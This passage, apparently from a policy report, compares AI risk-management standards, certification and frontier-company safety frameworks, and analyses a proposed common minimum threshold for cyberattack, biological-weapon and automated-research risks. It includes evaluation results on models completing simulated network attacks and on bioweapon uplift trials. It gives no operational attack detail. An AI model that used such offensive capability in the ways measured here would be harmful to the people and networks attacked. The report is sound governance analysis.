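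### Democratic choice and risks that cross borders

One defence of national variation is that elected governments should decide how much risk their people accept. Singapore's ban on deepfakes of election candidates protects voters from deception, but citizens elsewhere might see it as a threat to satire. Under the OECD's principle, governments should protect both information and free expression, and no expert can calculate the right balance for every country. Most people harmed by a faulty hiring tool or bank chatbot live under the government that set the rules, and they can vote it out.

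Some variation, however, is unintended. A country may be late in appointing an authority under the EU AI Act because it lacks staff, or a company may mistake a total number of operations for a speed because the wording is unclear. A government can remove such differences without overriding anyone's values.

The case for a single standard is strongest when the people at risk have no vote on the rules. Australians had no say in how the United States regulates OpenAI, yet an OpenAI model entered their health system's portal. Australia's planned standards will cover companies that operate in the country, but an AI agent can attack an Australian network even if its developer has no business there. Oates identified this spillover problem among local governments, but between countries there is no central government to correct it.

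Someone would have to write a single standard, and the governments that could do most to make it effective have not joined the existing efforts. A text that the United States, China and the EU could all sign now might be as general as the OECD's AI principles, while a more specific one could commit every country to the same mistake.

The two claims are easier to reconcile if governments separate measuring a risk from deciding what to do about it. Canada and Japan could both accept the result of the same hacking test and still disagree on whether to allow the model. A shared test would not protect Canadians from a model that Japan allowed, so the two countries would also need to agree on a limit for the most severe risks. For other risks, a shared test would strengthen the democratic argument, because voters can judge their government's choice only if they can compare it with other governments'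 choices.

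## Management standards and certification

Standards bodies publish rules that organisations in any country can adopt, and outside auditors certify the organisations that comply. The best-known standard of this kind for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. This management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work on AI, not for how safe an AI system has to be. A certificate means that an auditor found suitable internal rules in place and in use, but the organisation writes many of those rules itself.

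### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

A company that wants a certificate has to make several choices and write them down:

- The scope defines which activities, products and AI systems the management system covers.
- The risk criteria determine which risks the company will accept.
- The controls are measures for dealing with risks, such as human oversight or checks on suppliers. The standard lists 38 of them in nine areas, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and the company selects those that apply.
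- The statement of applicability lists the company's controls and justifies each exclusion.

The company also chooses its own tests and decides who may override the results. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore leaves the scope, measurement procedure, threshold and final judgement behind a safety rating to the company. But it requires the company to document its approach, assess how its systems could affect people, audit itself and correct problems.

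The outside audit has two stages. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces the audit rules in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). In stage 1, auditors study the company's documents to understand how the system should work. In stage 2, they use interviews, observation and records to check whether it works that way and whether the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They examine only a sample, so they can miss problems. They return at least once a year, and the company needs a recertification audit in the third year.

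### Two certified companies

Suppose a retailer wants to buy software that screens job applications. Companies A and B each sell such a tool and hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. To test for discrimination, each company gives its tool applications from equally qualified men and women and divides the share of women the tool recommends by the share of men. Both tools initially recommend 35% of the women and 50% of the men, a ratio of 0.70.

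| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Building and running the tool | Running the tool, with a model from a supplier |
| Controls for training data | Included | Excluded, because the supplier trains the model |
| Lowest acceptable ratio | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| First test result | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Response | Retrains the model and reaches 0.85 | Accepts the result |
| Certificate | Yes | Yes |

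Both companies followed their own rules, so both can pass. Even if Company B's auditor thinks 0.65 is too lenient, auditors have to record each failure against a specific requirement, and ISO/IEC 42001 contains no minimum ratio. They must also check that the company has identified the controls it needs based on its risk assessment, but Company B concluded in its assessment that the risk was acceptable.

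The retailer learns from the certificates that both companies have assessed their risks and that an outsider has checked some of their work. That is a reason to prefer these companies to a seller who can show neither. But to learn that Company A's tool is fairer, the retailer needs the test results, which it can compare in this example only because both companies ran the same test.

The statements of applicability would help a little by showing that Company B has no controls for training data, but they might not show that it accepts a ratio of 0.65. Some companies, such as the German software company SAP, publish theirs. Otherwise the retailer has to ask the seller, because certification bodies must keep most client information confidential, although they must confirm a certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks.

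The rules also limit what a seller can advertise. Each certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services. Company A may tell customers that it has a certified management system, but not that its hiring tool is certified. A company whose certificate covered only its work on a chatbot could not imply that it also covered its hiring tool.

### Rules for certification bodies

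In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. National accreditation boards such as NABCB check whether certification bodies meet these requirements.

Some of the rules protect independence. A certification body may not advise its clients on managing AI or carry out their internal audits, and the people who decide whether to grant a certificate must not have done the audit. The client still pays for the audit, so a certification body could lose business by being strict.

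The rules also require an auditor to have at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI, and 24 hours of training in auditing. The leader of an audit team normally needs experience from three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because few people had that when the standard came out, three information security audits can count instead during a transition period of up to two years. These requirements may suit an audit of a company's procedures, but one year of work with AI would not prepare most people to judge whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

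ISO/IEC 42006 also limits how far a company can narrow its scope. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, so Company B could not leave discrimination out of its assessment of a hiring tool. A company may ask to withhold source code or data from the auditors, but the audit cannot go ahead if the auditors need that material to do it adequately.

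These rules make audits more alike, but they do not give companies common risk criteria or stop certification bodies from interpreting requirements differently. Before an audit, the certification body and the applicant must resolve any known difference in how they understand the requirements. They do this privately, so two certification bodies can settle the same question differently without noticing.

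### The NIST AI framework and its profiles

In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It has four functions. "Govern" means assigning responsibilities and building a culture in which people take risk seriously. "Map" means working out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. "Measure" means testing and tracking the risks. "Manage" means deciding what to do about them.

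The framework has a similar purpose to ISO/IEC 42001, but it has no internationally accepted certification, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* points out. It also does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

Organisations adapt the framework by writing profiles, which apply its functions to a particular setting. A profile might cover one use, such as hiring, or a technology that many sectors share. NIST's profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, describes twelve risks and suggests actions for each. An organisation can also write one profile of its current practice and another of the practice it wants, then plan how to close the gap.

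Profiles can reduce divergence or add to it. If Companies A and B each wrote their own profile for hiring tools, they could choose different measures of discrimination, and NIST does not require a common template. If both companies instead followed one profile, written by an industry group, that named the measure, the retailer could compare their results. But adopting that profile would be voluntary, and the company with the worse result would have the most reason to decline.

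### A fixed baseline in SP 800-53

NIST takes a firmer approach to computer security. Its catalogue SP 800-53 lists security and privacy controls for US federal systems, and agencies start from a fixed set of these controls.

An agency rates how much harm would follow if someone disclosed a system's information, altered it or made it unavailable. Each rating is low, moderate or high, and the highest of the three determines the system's category. If a leak from a payroll system would cause moderate harm and the other two ratings are low, the system's category is moderate. NIST publishes a baseline of controls for each category.

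The agency then tailors the baseline. It can drop a control that does not apply, replace one with another that gives similar protection, or add more. It must document each decision and the reason for it in the system's security plan, which a responsible official reviews and approves.

Some controls also contain blanks for the agency to fill in. For example, all three baselines include a limit on consecutive failed login attempts, but the agency chooses the number. If one agency allows three attempts and another allows ten, both have the control, and someone who reads their plans can see the difference.

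Under SP 800-53, two systems in the same category start with the same controls, so a reader can compare their plans by looking at how each departs from that starting set. If one plan has four departures and another has thirty, the reader knows where to ask questions, although one of the four could matter more than all thirty. Companies that use ISO/IEC 42001 also justify the controls they exclude, but they don't share a required starting set, because each company decides from its own risk assessment how much of the standard's reference list it needs.

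A baseline also has weaknesses. An agency can rate a system too low and start from a weaker set of controls, much as agencies can avoid OMB's minimum practices by deciding that a use of AI is not high-impact. A list of controls shows little about how well they work. Although security experts have decades of experience with attacks on ordinary computer systems, they are still learning which safeguards work for frontier AI.

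### Europe's delayed standards

European standards can have a legal effect that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lacks. When the European Commission needs technical detail for a law, it can ask the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards. The Commission reviews each one and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

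The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The EU postponed the duties for these systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the standards were missing.

The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how companies govern, document and control AI systems throughout the systems' life. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it deals with how a company works, not how a system must perform. CEN and CENELEC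 were still developing the other standards in October.

One of these, EN 18228, covers risk management. The drafting committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. Public consultation in Germany did not end until 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards body.

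According to an earlier entry, DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the draft of EN 18228 requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". If the final version keeps this approach, Company A could still set its limit at 0.80 and Company B at 0.65, unless another standard or a regulator specified the level. Both would at least have to write down a criterion that an authority could challenge.

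As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to the Code of Practice, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard does.

A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish who sits on the drafting committee or whose interests its members represent. The committee's minutes were not public either, and the complainant argued that large technology companies dominated the committee. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Public minutes would also help with interpretation, because a regulator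 unsure about a phrase could look up what problem the drafters meant it to solve.

### Company frameworks and formal risk standards

Frontier AI companies developed their safety frameworks largely outside this system. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a study led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including the general standard ISO 31000, its adaptation to AI and a standard for medical devices. It leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one part of that standard.

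The two kinds of document describe similar steps, but their terms only partly match.

| Term in formal standards | Closest match in company frameworks | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | A list of severe risks | The standards describe how to search for risks, while companies mostly start from a fixed list |
| Risk criteria | Capability thresholds | Companies rarely link thresholds to the likelihood and severity of harm |
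| Risk analysis | Model evaluations | Companies rarely explain what a test result implies about real-world risk |
| Risk evaluation | Comparing a model with a threshold | The term is easy to confuse with "model evaluation", which belongs to risk analysis |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards or mitigations | Companies list measures but rarely explain how they will put them in place |

Even "risk" has no single meaning. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the medical device standard defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A company that aims to lead the market could count a delayed release as a risk under the first definition, but under the second only if the delay harmed someone. OpenAI's framework uses a third meaning, the risk that a model adds to a baseline. Companies told to adopt standard vocabulary would therefore also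 have to agree on which standard to use.

Thresholds are hard to compare even within one company because they are only weakly linked to risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy had one level 4 threshold for weapons and another for automated AI research, but Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether such levels represent equal risk. In aviation, an engineer can compare an engine fault with a software fault because both are measured in failures per flight hour. Catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

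The frameworks are ahead of the standards in other respects. Some include channels for reporting serious incidents, outside stress tests, and quick early tests that trigger deeper ones, all of which are rare in general risk standards. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine the strengths of both. They compared published documents and acknowledge that companies may do more internally than they disclose. Anthropic has also rewritten its framework since the comparison.

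### Process rules and fixed limits

Defenders of process standards can argue that fixed limits go out of date too quickly in AI. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while AI companies revise their safety frameworks far more often. Anthropic's sixfold testing buffer, for example, lasted only about a year. A limit based on ExploitBench would have stopped being useful once Astra scored 100%, because the benchmark could no longer distinguish it from a more capable successor. A rule requiring companies to replace tests when models became too capable for them would still apply.

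Process rules also avoid the need to certify each model separately. A company that releases a new model every few months can keep the same certificate as long as it follows its procedures. However, auditors return only once a year, so several models may be released and withdrawn between visits.

Process standards last partly because they leave the parts that change quickly, such as tests and thresholds, to companies. That is a good reason to keep numbers out of a document that takes years to revise, but a weaker reason to let each company choose its own, because readers need companies to use the same tests and thresholds to compare their assessments.

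NIST's security rules suggest a way to keep a stable process without giving up shared requirements. In 2020 NIST moved the baselines out of SP 800-53 into a separate publication, so it can revise them without rewriting the whole catalogue. An AI standard could likewise set out a lasting process and refer to a separate list of tests and limits that experts update several times a year. This would work only if companies accepted someone's authority to change the list and each report stated which version the company had used.

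## A common minimum threshold with shared measurement

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed common floors, or minimum requirements that every frontier AI company must meet and may exceed. Each floor would have a shared measurement procedure so that outsiders could check every company's models the same way. The researchers considered three risks that the leading companies already track and reached a different kind of result for each.

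| Risk | What the floor would measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Whether a model can complete a simulated attack on a company network | A provisional floor |
| Biological weapons | How much a model raises the chance of a successful attack | No floor yet, because the evidence is too thin |
| Automated AI research | How fast AI is improving compared with its past trend | A floor that companies could apply now |

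They offer this as a method for comparing companies, not as a finished set of numbers.

### Expected harm

For cyberattack and biological weapons, the method starts from expected harm, the average yearly harm from one type of attack:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The researchers calculate this for a world without AI and for a world with the model. The difference is the harm the model adds, which they sum over all types of attack.

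Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at one type of attack, 10% succeed, and each success causes $2 million of damage. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.10 × $2 million = $200 million a year. Once a new model is on public sale, criminals make 1,500 attempts a year and 12% succeed, so the expected harm rises by $160 million to 1,500 × 0.12 × $2 million = $360 million a year.

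The last step multiplies the added harm by a factor for how widely the company releases the model. The multiplier is 1 if any paying customer can use the model. If only vetted customers could use it, the multiplier might be 0.05, which would reduce the added harm to $8 million. If the company published the model's weights, anyone could copy the model and remove its safeguards, so the multiplier might be 2 and the added harm $320 million. Whether a model is acceptable can therefore depend on how the company releases it.

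Because the baseline excludes AI, it does not rise each time a rival releases a model, as it can under a marginal-risk clause. Measuring expected harm also puts OpenAI's ability thresholds and Google DeepMind's added-harm thresholds on one scale. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) had already argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* for limits on risk that inform companies' capability thresholds. Regulators could then let companies choose their safeguards and avoid requiring measures that soon go out of date. But the method's reliability depends on its estimates of attempts, success rates and harm.

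### The trigger for cyberattack

The proposed cyber floor relies on The Last Ones rather than on those estimates. In this test from the UK's AI Security Institute, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the full attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Every company would use the same software around the model and the same budget of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), and would set its number of attempts in advance.

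Anterola and colleagues set the threshold at zero because no model had completed the attack before 2026, so the first completions marked a real change in ability. They also thought a threshold of zero would be easier to defend than one of, say, 5%.

Two models released in April 2026 show what the floor could add. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI rated the model "High" for hacking, added safeguards and set up a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10. Yet Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold, so although the company could still take precautions, outsiders had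 no written rule to hold it to. The common floor would have required both companies to act.

### One success is enough

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's long-run success rate. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval, gives a 95% range of about 3% to 56% for a model that succeeds twice in ten attempts. The floor applies if the lower end of this range is above zero. Anterola and colleagues chose this rule so that the outcome would not depend on a single lucky run.

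The rule does not have that effect. The lower end of the range is the success rate, *p*, at which a model would do at least as well as it did only 2.5% of the time. For one success in ten attempts, this means:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.0025, or 0.25%

That is above zero. The lower end of the confidence interval would also be above zero for one success in a thousand attempts, because a model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed. The rule is therefore the same as "at least one success".

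A cut-off of 5% for the lower end would guard against a single lucky run:

| Successes in 10 attempts | Lower end of the range | Meets the proposed rule (above 0%) | Meets a stricter test (above 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No | No |
| 1 | 0.25% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 2.5% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 6.7% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 26% | Yes | Yes |

But with ten attempts, this cut-off would miss many capable models. GPT-5.5 would have fallen short with its first result of 2 in 10, but passed with the 3 in 10 that the AI Security Institute reported later. A model that succeeds 20% of the time in the long run has only a 32% chance of getting the three successes it needs. With 40 attempts, it would need six successes and have an 84% chance of getting them.

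It is also debatable whether a minimum threshold should discount lucky successes. If the test works properly, one full completion proves that the model can do the task, and an attacker can make ten attempts too. A rule of "at least one success" would be defensible, as long as someone inspected the successful run for errors in the test.

The minimum threshold needs a common number of attempts, which the proposal does not specify. A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of triggering the proposed rule in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred, so a company that tests less is less likely to have to act. Zero successes in ten attempts is also weak evidence of safety, because it is consistent with a true success rate of up to 31%. Anterola and colleagues list two models with this result as succeeding less than 5% of the time, but ten failures are too few to establish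 that.

### Why the computing budget has to be fixed

A model with a larger token budget can try more approaches, recover from mistakes and work for longer. In the simulated attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If the standard doesn't fix the budget, Company A could test a model with 10 million tokens and report no completions, while Company B tests an equally capable model with 100 million and reports two, so only Company B would have to strengthen its safeguards.

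A fixed compute budget makes results comparable but can hide progress. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied up to twelve models on seven difficult benchmarks, with budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual on the five they ran themselves. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. Small-budget tests can therefore increasingly understate what the best models can do.

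The AI Security Institute accepts this drawback in a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, where it limits models to 2.5 million tokens to compare them over time. It expects that performance on its simulated networks would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched token budgets over a wide range and reporting the whole curve instead of one score. A common threshold could judge models at 100 million tokens and also require results at higher budgets, so that readers could see whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of tokens. The researchers also found that scores rose when models could submit repeated answers and, on some benchmarks, when they were told whether each answer was correct. The shared procedure must therefore also specify how many answers a model may submit and whether it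 receives this feedback.

### What the dollar figures can support

Anterola and colleagues also estimate the harm from a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They start with a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, plausibly between $100 billion and $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack and assume an amount that AI would add to each.

The estimate for phishing that steals login details, for example, assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, for a total of $80 billion. It also assumes that AI leads to 20% more attempts and that 12% of the extra attempts succeed, which adds 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion. Across all ten types of attack, a model on public sale adds an estimated $67.9 billion of harm.

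The researchers chose the inputs for each type of attack to make the baseline total $500 billion. They call the numbers illustrative and advise against using them for release decisions without independent validation. The same calculation gives $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack, because most of the total comes from phishing and other common crimes. The dollar figures therefore cannot justify setting the threshold at the first completion.

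The calculation also omits harm that the formula should include, because it counts only the extra attempts and not the higher success rate of attacks that criminals would have made anyway. In the earlier example, this would give 500 × 0.12 × $2 million = $120 million instead of $160 million. But it also omits the benefits of AI for defenders. If better defences prevented 75% of the added harm from the simpler crimes, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

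Different types of attack also overlap, since criminals may use a stolen password to begin a ransomware attack. Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks for such problems. These models represent how one event changes the probability of another, and researchers can update them as evidence arrives. They would handle the overlap better but would still need reliable data.

The $67.9 billion estimate is far above the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but that definition covers a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. If the limit were $1 billion a year, a company would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. That target would be about 7% at the low end of the range for global cybercrime and about 0.7% at the high end.

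No company has shown that its safeguards achieve this. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's hacking tests does not measure effective access, because monitoring might stop some of the requests that Astra accepts, and a thief who stole the model could avoid the safeguards altogether. To estimate effective access, an auditor would also need to know how often criminals pass customer checks and evade monitoring. The expected-harm method is useful for identifying these missing measurements, even though its dollar totals are unreliable.

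### A floor that the leading models have passed

The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended network. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 2026, two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off had broken into a much better defended network in every completed run. Models this capable are clearly past the proposed floor, so the floor can no longer distinguish them from Mythos Preview.

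Anterola and colleagues anticipated the need for higher thresholds for models that find unknown flaws by themselves and for models that attack well-defended targets from start to finish. They suggest tests for some of these abilities but set no pass marks. They also conclude that companies cannot yet share a minimum threshold at OpenAI's Critical level, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no equivalent. The proposal is therefore least useful for the most dangerous models, such as Astra.

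The minimum threshold can still be useful because companies behind the leaders will reach it later and would then have to act, even if their own frameworks had no hacking threshold. But the proposal does not specify which safeguards they must add, and it leaves release decisions to each company. Two companies could cross the threshold on the same day with comparable test results, after which one might restrict its model to vetted customers and the other might add a filter.

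### Missing evidence on biological weapons

Companies already word their thresholds for biological weapons similarly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on assessing whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. Companies use words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" for the amount of help that meets the threshold, and the Forum acknowledges that the ambiguity of these words may make their assessments hard to compare.

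Anterola and colleagues tried to replace these adjectives with a number but concluded that they could not yet. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. A simplified example with four stages shows why it matters which stage AI helps with. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of making a workable plan, and a 10% chance each of obtaining the materials, producing the weapon and delivering it. The chance of completing all four stages is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.08%. If AI raised the chance of making a workable plan to 100%, the overall chance would rise only to 0.1%. If AI instead doubled the chance of producing the weapon to 20%, the overall chance would rise to 0.16%.

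Most existing tests measure knowledge and planning, where models already do very well, but there are no agreed tests for the stages that require materials and practical skill. Anthropic has run trials to measure how much its models help people with the whole process. Participants' scores were 1.82 times higher with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times higher with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of two. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. These trials were small, came without confidence intervals and cannot be repeated by outsiders, so the apparent rise and fall may be noise.

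Researchers can check estimates of cyberattacks against records of real ones. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so estimates of their success depend on experts' judgement. Some difficult stages of an attack may also be easier than they seem, because an attacker who fails to obtain material in one way may try another. If two independent routes each offered a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried both would have a 19% chance of completing that stage.

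The researchers therefore describe what a future minimum threshold would require. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would simulate many combinations of those estimates. A model would meet the threshold if the overall chance of success rose by more than a preset factor, such as two, in at least a tenth of the simulations. The increase would have to come mainly from the difficult practical stages. Choosing a number today would make companies' reports look comparable when they are not, which supports the decision to wait. Until then, each company has to decide for itself how much help is "significant".

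### A rate-of-progress test for AI research

Automated AI research has no single path to harm, so the researchers did not base its limit on expected harm. They looked for a limit that fits the thresholds the leading companies have already published. OpenAI's threshold is developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is two years of progress in one year. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates.

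If "several months" in OpenAI's threshold means three, OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds involve the same amount of extra progress. Under OpenAI's, three months at five times the trend rate produce 15 months of progress. Under Anthropic's, 12 months at twice the trend rate produce 24. Both are 12 months more than usual. The proposed floor uses OpenAI's version, which is AI progress at at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. This is the less demanding rule because a company would need more advanced AI to reach that speed.

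To measure progress, the researchers use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They apply the test to Mythos Preview as follows:

1. Anthropic's earlier models improved from 122 to 138 points in 357 days, or about 16.4 points a year. This is the trend.
2. Mythos Preview scored 161 points, 16 more than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is about 43.6 points a year. The researchers skipped the model in between, because it was less than three months older than Mythos Preview.
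3. Progress was therefore 43.6 / 16.4 ≈ 2.7 times faster than the trend, well below five.

Companies could use this test now, because it requires only scores and release dates. But the two thresholds are equivalent only for those exact speeds and periods. A company that progressed at four times the normal speed for a year would make 36 months of extra progress, three times as much as the common threshold is meant to allow, without crossing it. If the pace measured for Mythos Preview lasted a year and AI was the cause, that pace would cross Anthropic's threshold but not the common one. Limiting the extra progress, for example to 12 months' worth within any year, would prevent this.

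The test also relies on release dates, because outsiders often don't know when a company finished a model. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for another 134 days, the measured rate would have halved. The test doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration, which might instead come from more computing power. The researchers argue that such fast progress would deserve extra precautions whatever its cause.

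Finally, a model's score on the test reflects research done before that model could help. The test cannot account for expected future models, whereas Anthropic's November 2026 filing to investors did.

### The industry's position

The Frontier Model Forum supports more shared practice among companies but has not settled on a common limit. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that companies typically use one threshold to identify a dangerous ability, then a second to determine whether they may release the model or continue training it with safeguards in place. The proposed cyber floor would standardise only the first threshold.

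The Forum considers two baselines for these judgements. A fixed historical baseline keeps the standard clear and consistent, but it may leave a careful company behind less careful rivals and may not account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. A marginal-risk baseline adapts to such changes but can rise with each release, which the Forum calls "risk creep". The Forum leaves the choice open and suggests that harmonised practices across the industry would help.

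Under one option the Forum mentions, each company would commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough information about its safeguards for others to do the same. This would discourage any one company from having weaker safeguards than the rest. But if several companies weakened their safeguards together, the commitment would weaken too, whereas a minimum tied to a fixed test result would stay the same.

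The Forum's biosafety brief recommends that companies combine several kinds of evidence, because one evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. This helps show how dangerous a model is, but companies that combine evidence in different ways will again produce assessments that are hard to compare. They could instead set the minimum with one shared test and use other evidence only to justify stricter treatment. A dangerous model might still pass the shared test, but no company could use its own tests to dismiss a bad result.

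The Forum published both documents more than a year before the July 2026 proposal. Its members then included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The documents are evidence that the members saw value in common practices, but not that they would accept these particular floors. The Forum also recognises that companies should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable, and calls for public discussion of how to weigh AI's risks against its benefits.

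### When a minimum becomes the norm

A floor can also weaken safety if careful companies come to treat it as sufficient. Suppose Companies A, B and C add safeguards when a model completes the simulated attack in 5%, 10% and 40% of attempts, respectively, and a new common floor requires them at 20%. Company C has to become stricter. If Companies A and B relax their thresholds to 20%, the three companies will be easier to compare, but a model that succeeds in 15% of attempts will no longer trigger extra safeguards at A or B.

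The method for automated AI research makes this concern more serious, because the researchers deliberately chose the least demanding threshold that the companies had already accepted. That makes agreement easier, but it also gives the companies' existing choices the authority of a shared standard. In a related criticism, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones and so lowered the standards for military AI. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI in defence and other safety-critical systems should meet the risk limits that already apply there.

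Their argument is about who sets the limits, and does not show that companies relax stricter rules once a minimum exists. Companies can weaken their rules without a minimum, as Anthropic did when it dropped hacking from its framework. In the example, the minimum would improve safety if Company C's models were the main danger and Companies A and B kept their own thresholds. Companies A and B would have more reason to do so if every company had to publish its threshold and its result on the shared test, because customers and governments could then see which companies did more than the minimum.

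## Giving every assessor the same test case

A central body can give all assessors the same case and let them use their own methods, instead of setting a common minimum. Any difference between their answers then comes from the assessors. Bank regulators tried this in 2013 and measured how much the answers varied.

### How 32 banks rated the same borrowers

A bank must hold capital, mainly its shareholders' money, to absorb losses. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on global banking standards, bases the required amount on the bank's risk-weighted assets. These are its loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more. The bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets.

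With a supervisor's approval, a bank may use its own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much it would then lose. A bank that judges its loans safer therefore reports a higher capital ratio without holding more capital.

Banks' ordinary reports could not show how much these judgements mattered, because banks lend to different people. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) cites a study in which banks' average risk weights for home mortgages ranged from 5% to 80%. Some of that range is justified, since a cautious lender should have lower weights than a reckless one.

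The Committee therefore had 32 large international banks from 13 jurisdictions rate the same governments, banks and companies as borrowers. It also studied supervisors' data on more than 100 banks. In a companion exercise on trading risk, published that January, the Committee gave 15 banks the same hypothetical portfolios (Basel Committee, 2013).

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reported that the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed on how risky they were. These differences could move an outlier's capital ratio as much as two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. For 22 of the 32 banks, the effect was no more than one point.

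Suppose three banks each have €10 billion of capital and identical loans. The first calculates risk-weighted assets of €100 billion and reports a capital ratio of 10%. The second, which is more lenient, calculates €83 billion and reports 12%, while the third, which is more cautious, calculates €125 billion and reports 8%. An investor would think the second bank was the safest, although all three could absorb the same losses.

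The broader data showed that most of the variation in risk-weighted assets came from real differences in what banks owned. The shared borrowers let the Committee separate this justified variation from divergence. They also showed whether banks differed in the level of their estimates or in how they ranked borrowers. A supervisor can correct for a bank whose default estimates are always half as high as everyone else's, but no simple correction would work if banks ranked the borrowers in different orders.

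Banks agreed most about companies and least about governments. The Committee suggested that the differences were partly due to a lack of data, because the kinds of borrowers in the exercise rarely default.

### The output floor

Supervisors then tried to reduce the spread by reviewing banks' models. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank's review produced more than 5,000 findings and added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets. Arnal and Lannoo report that material variation remained.

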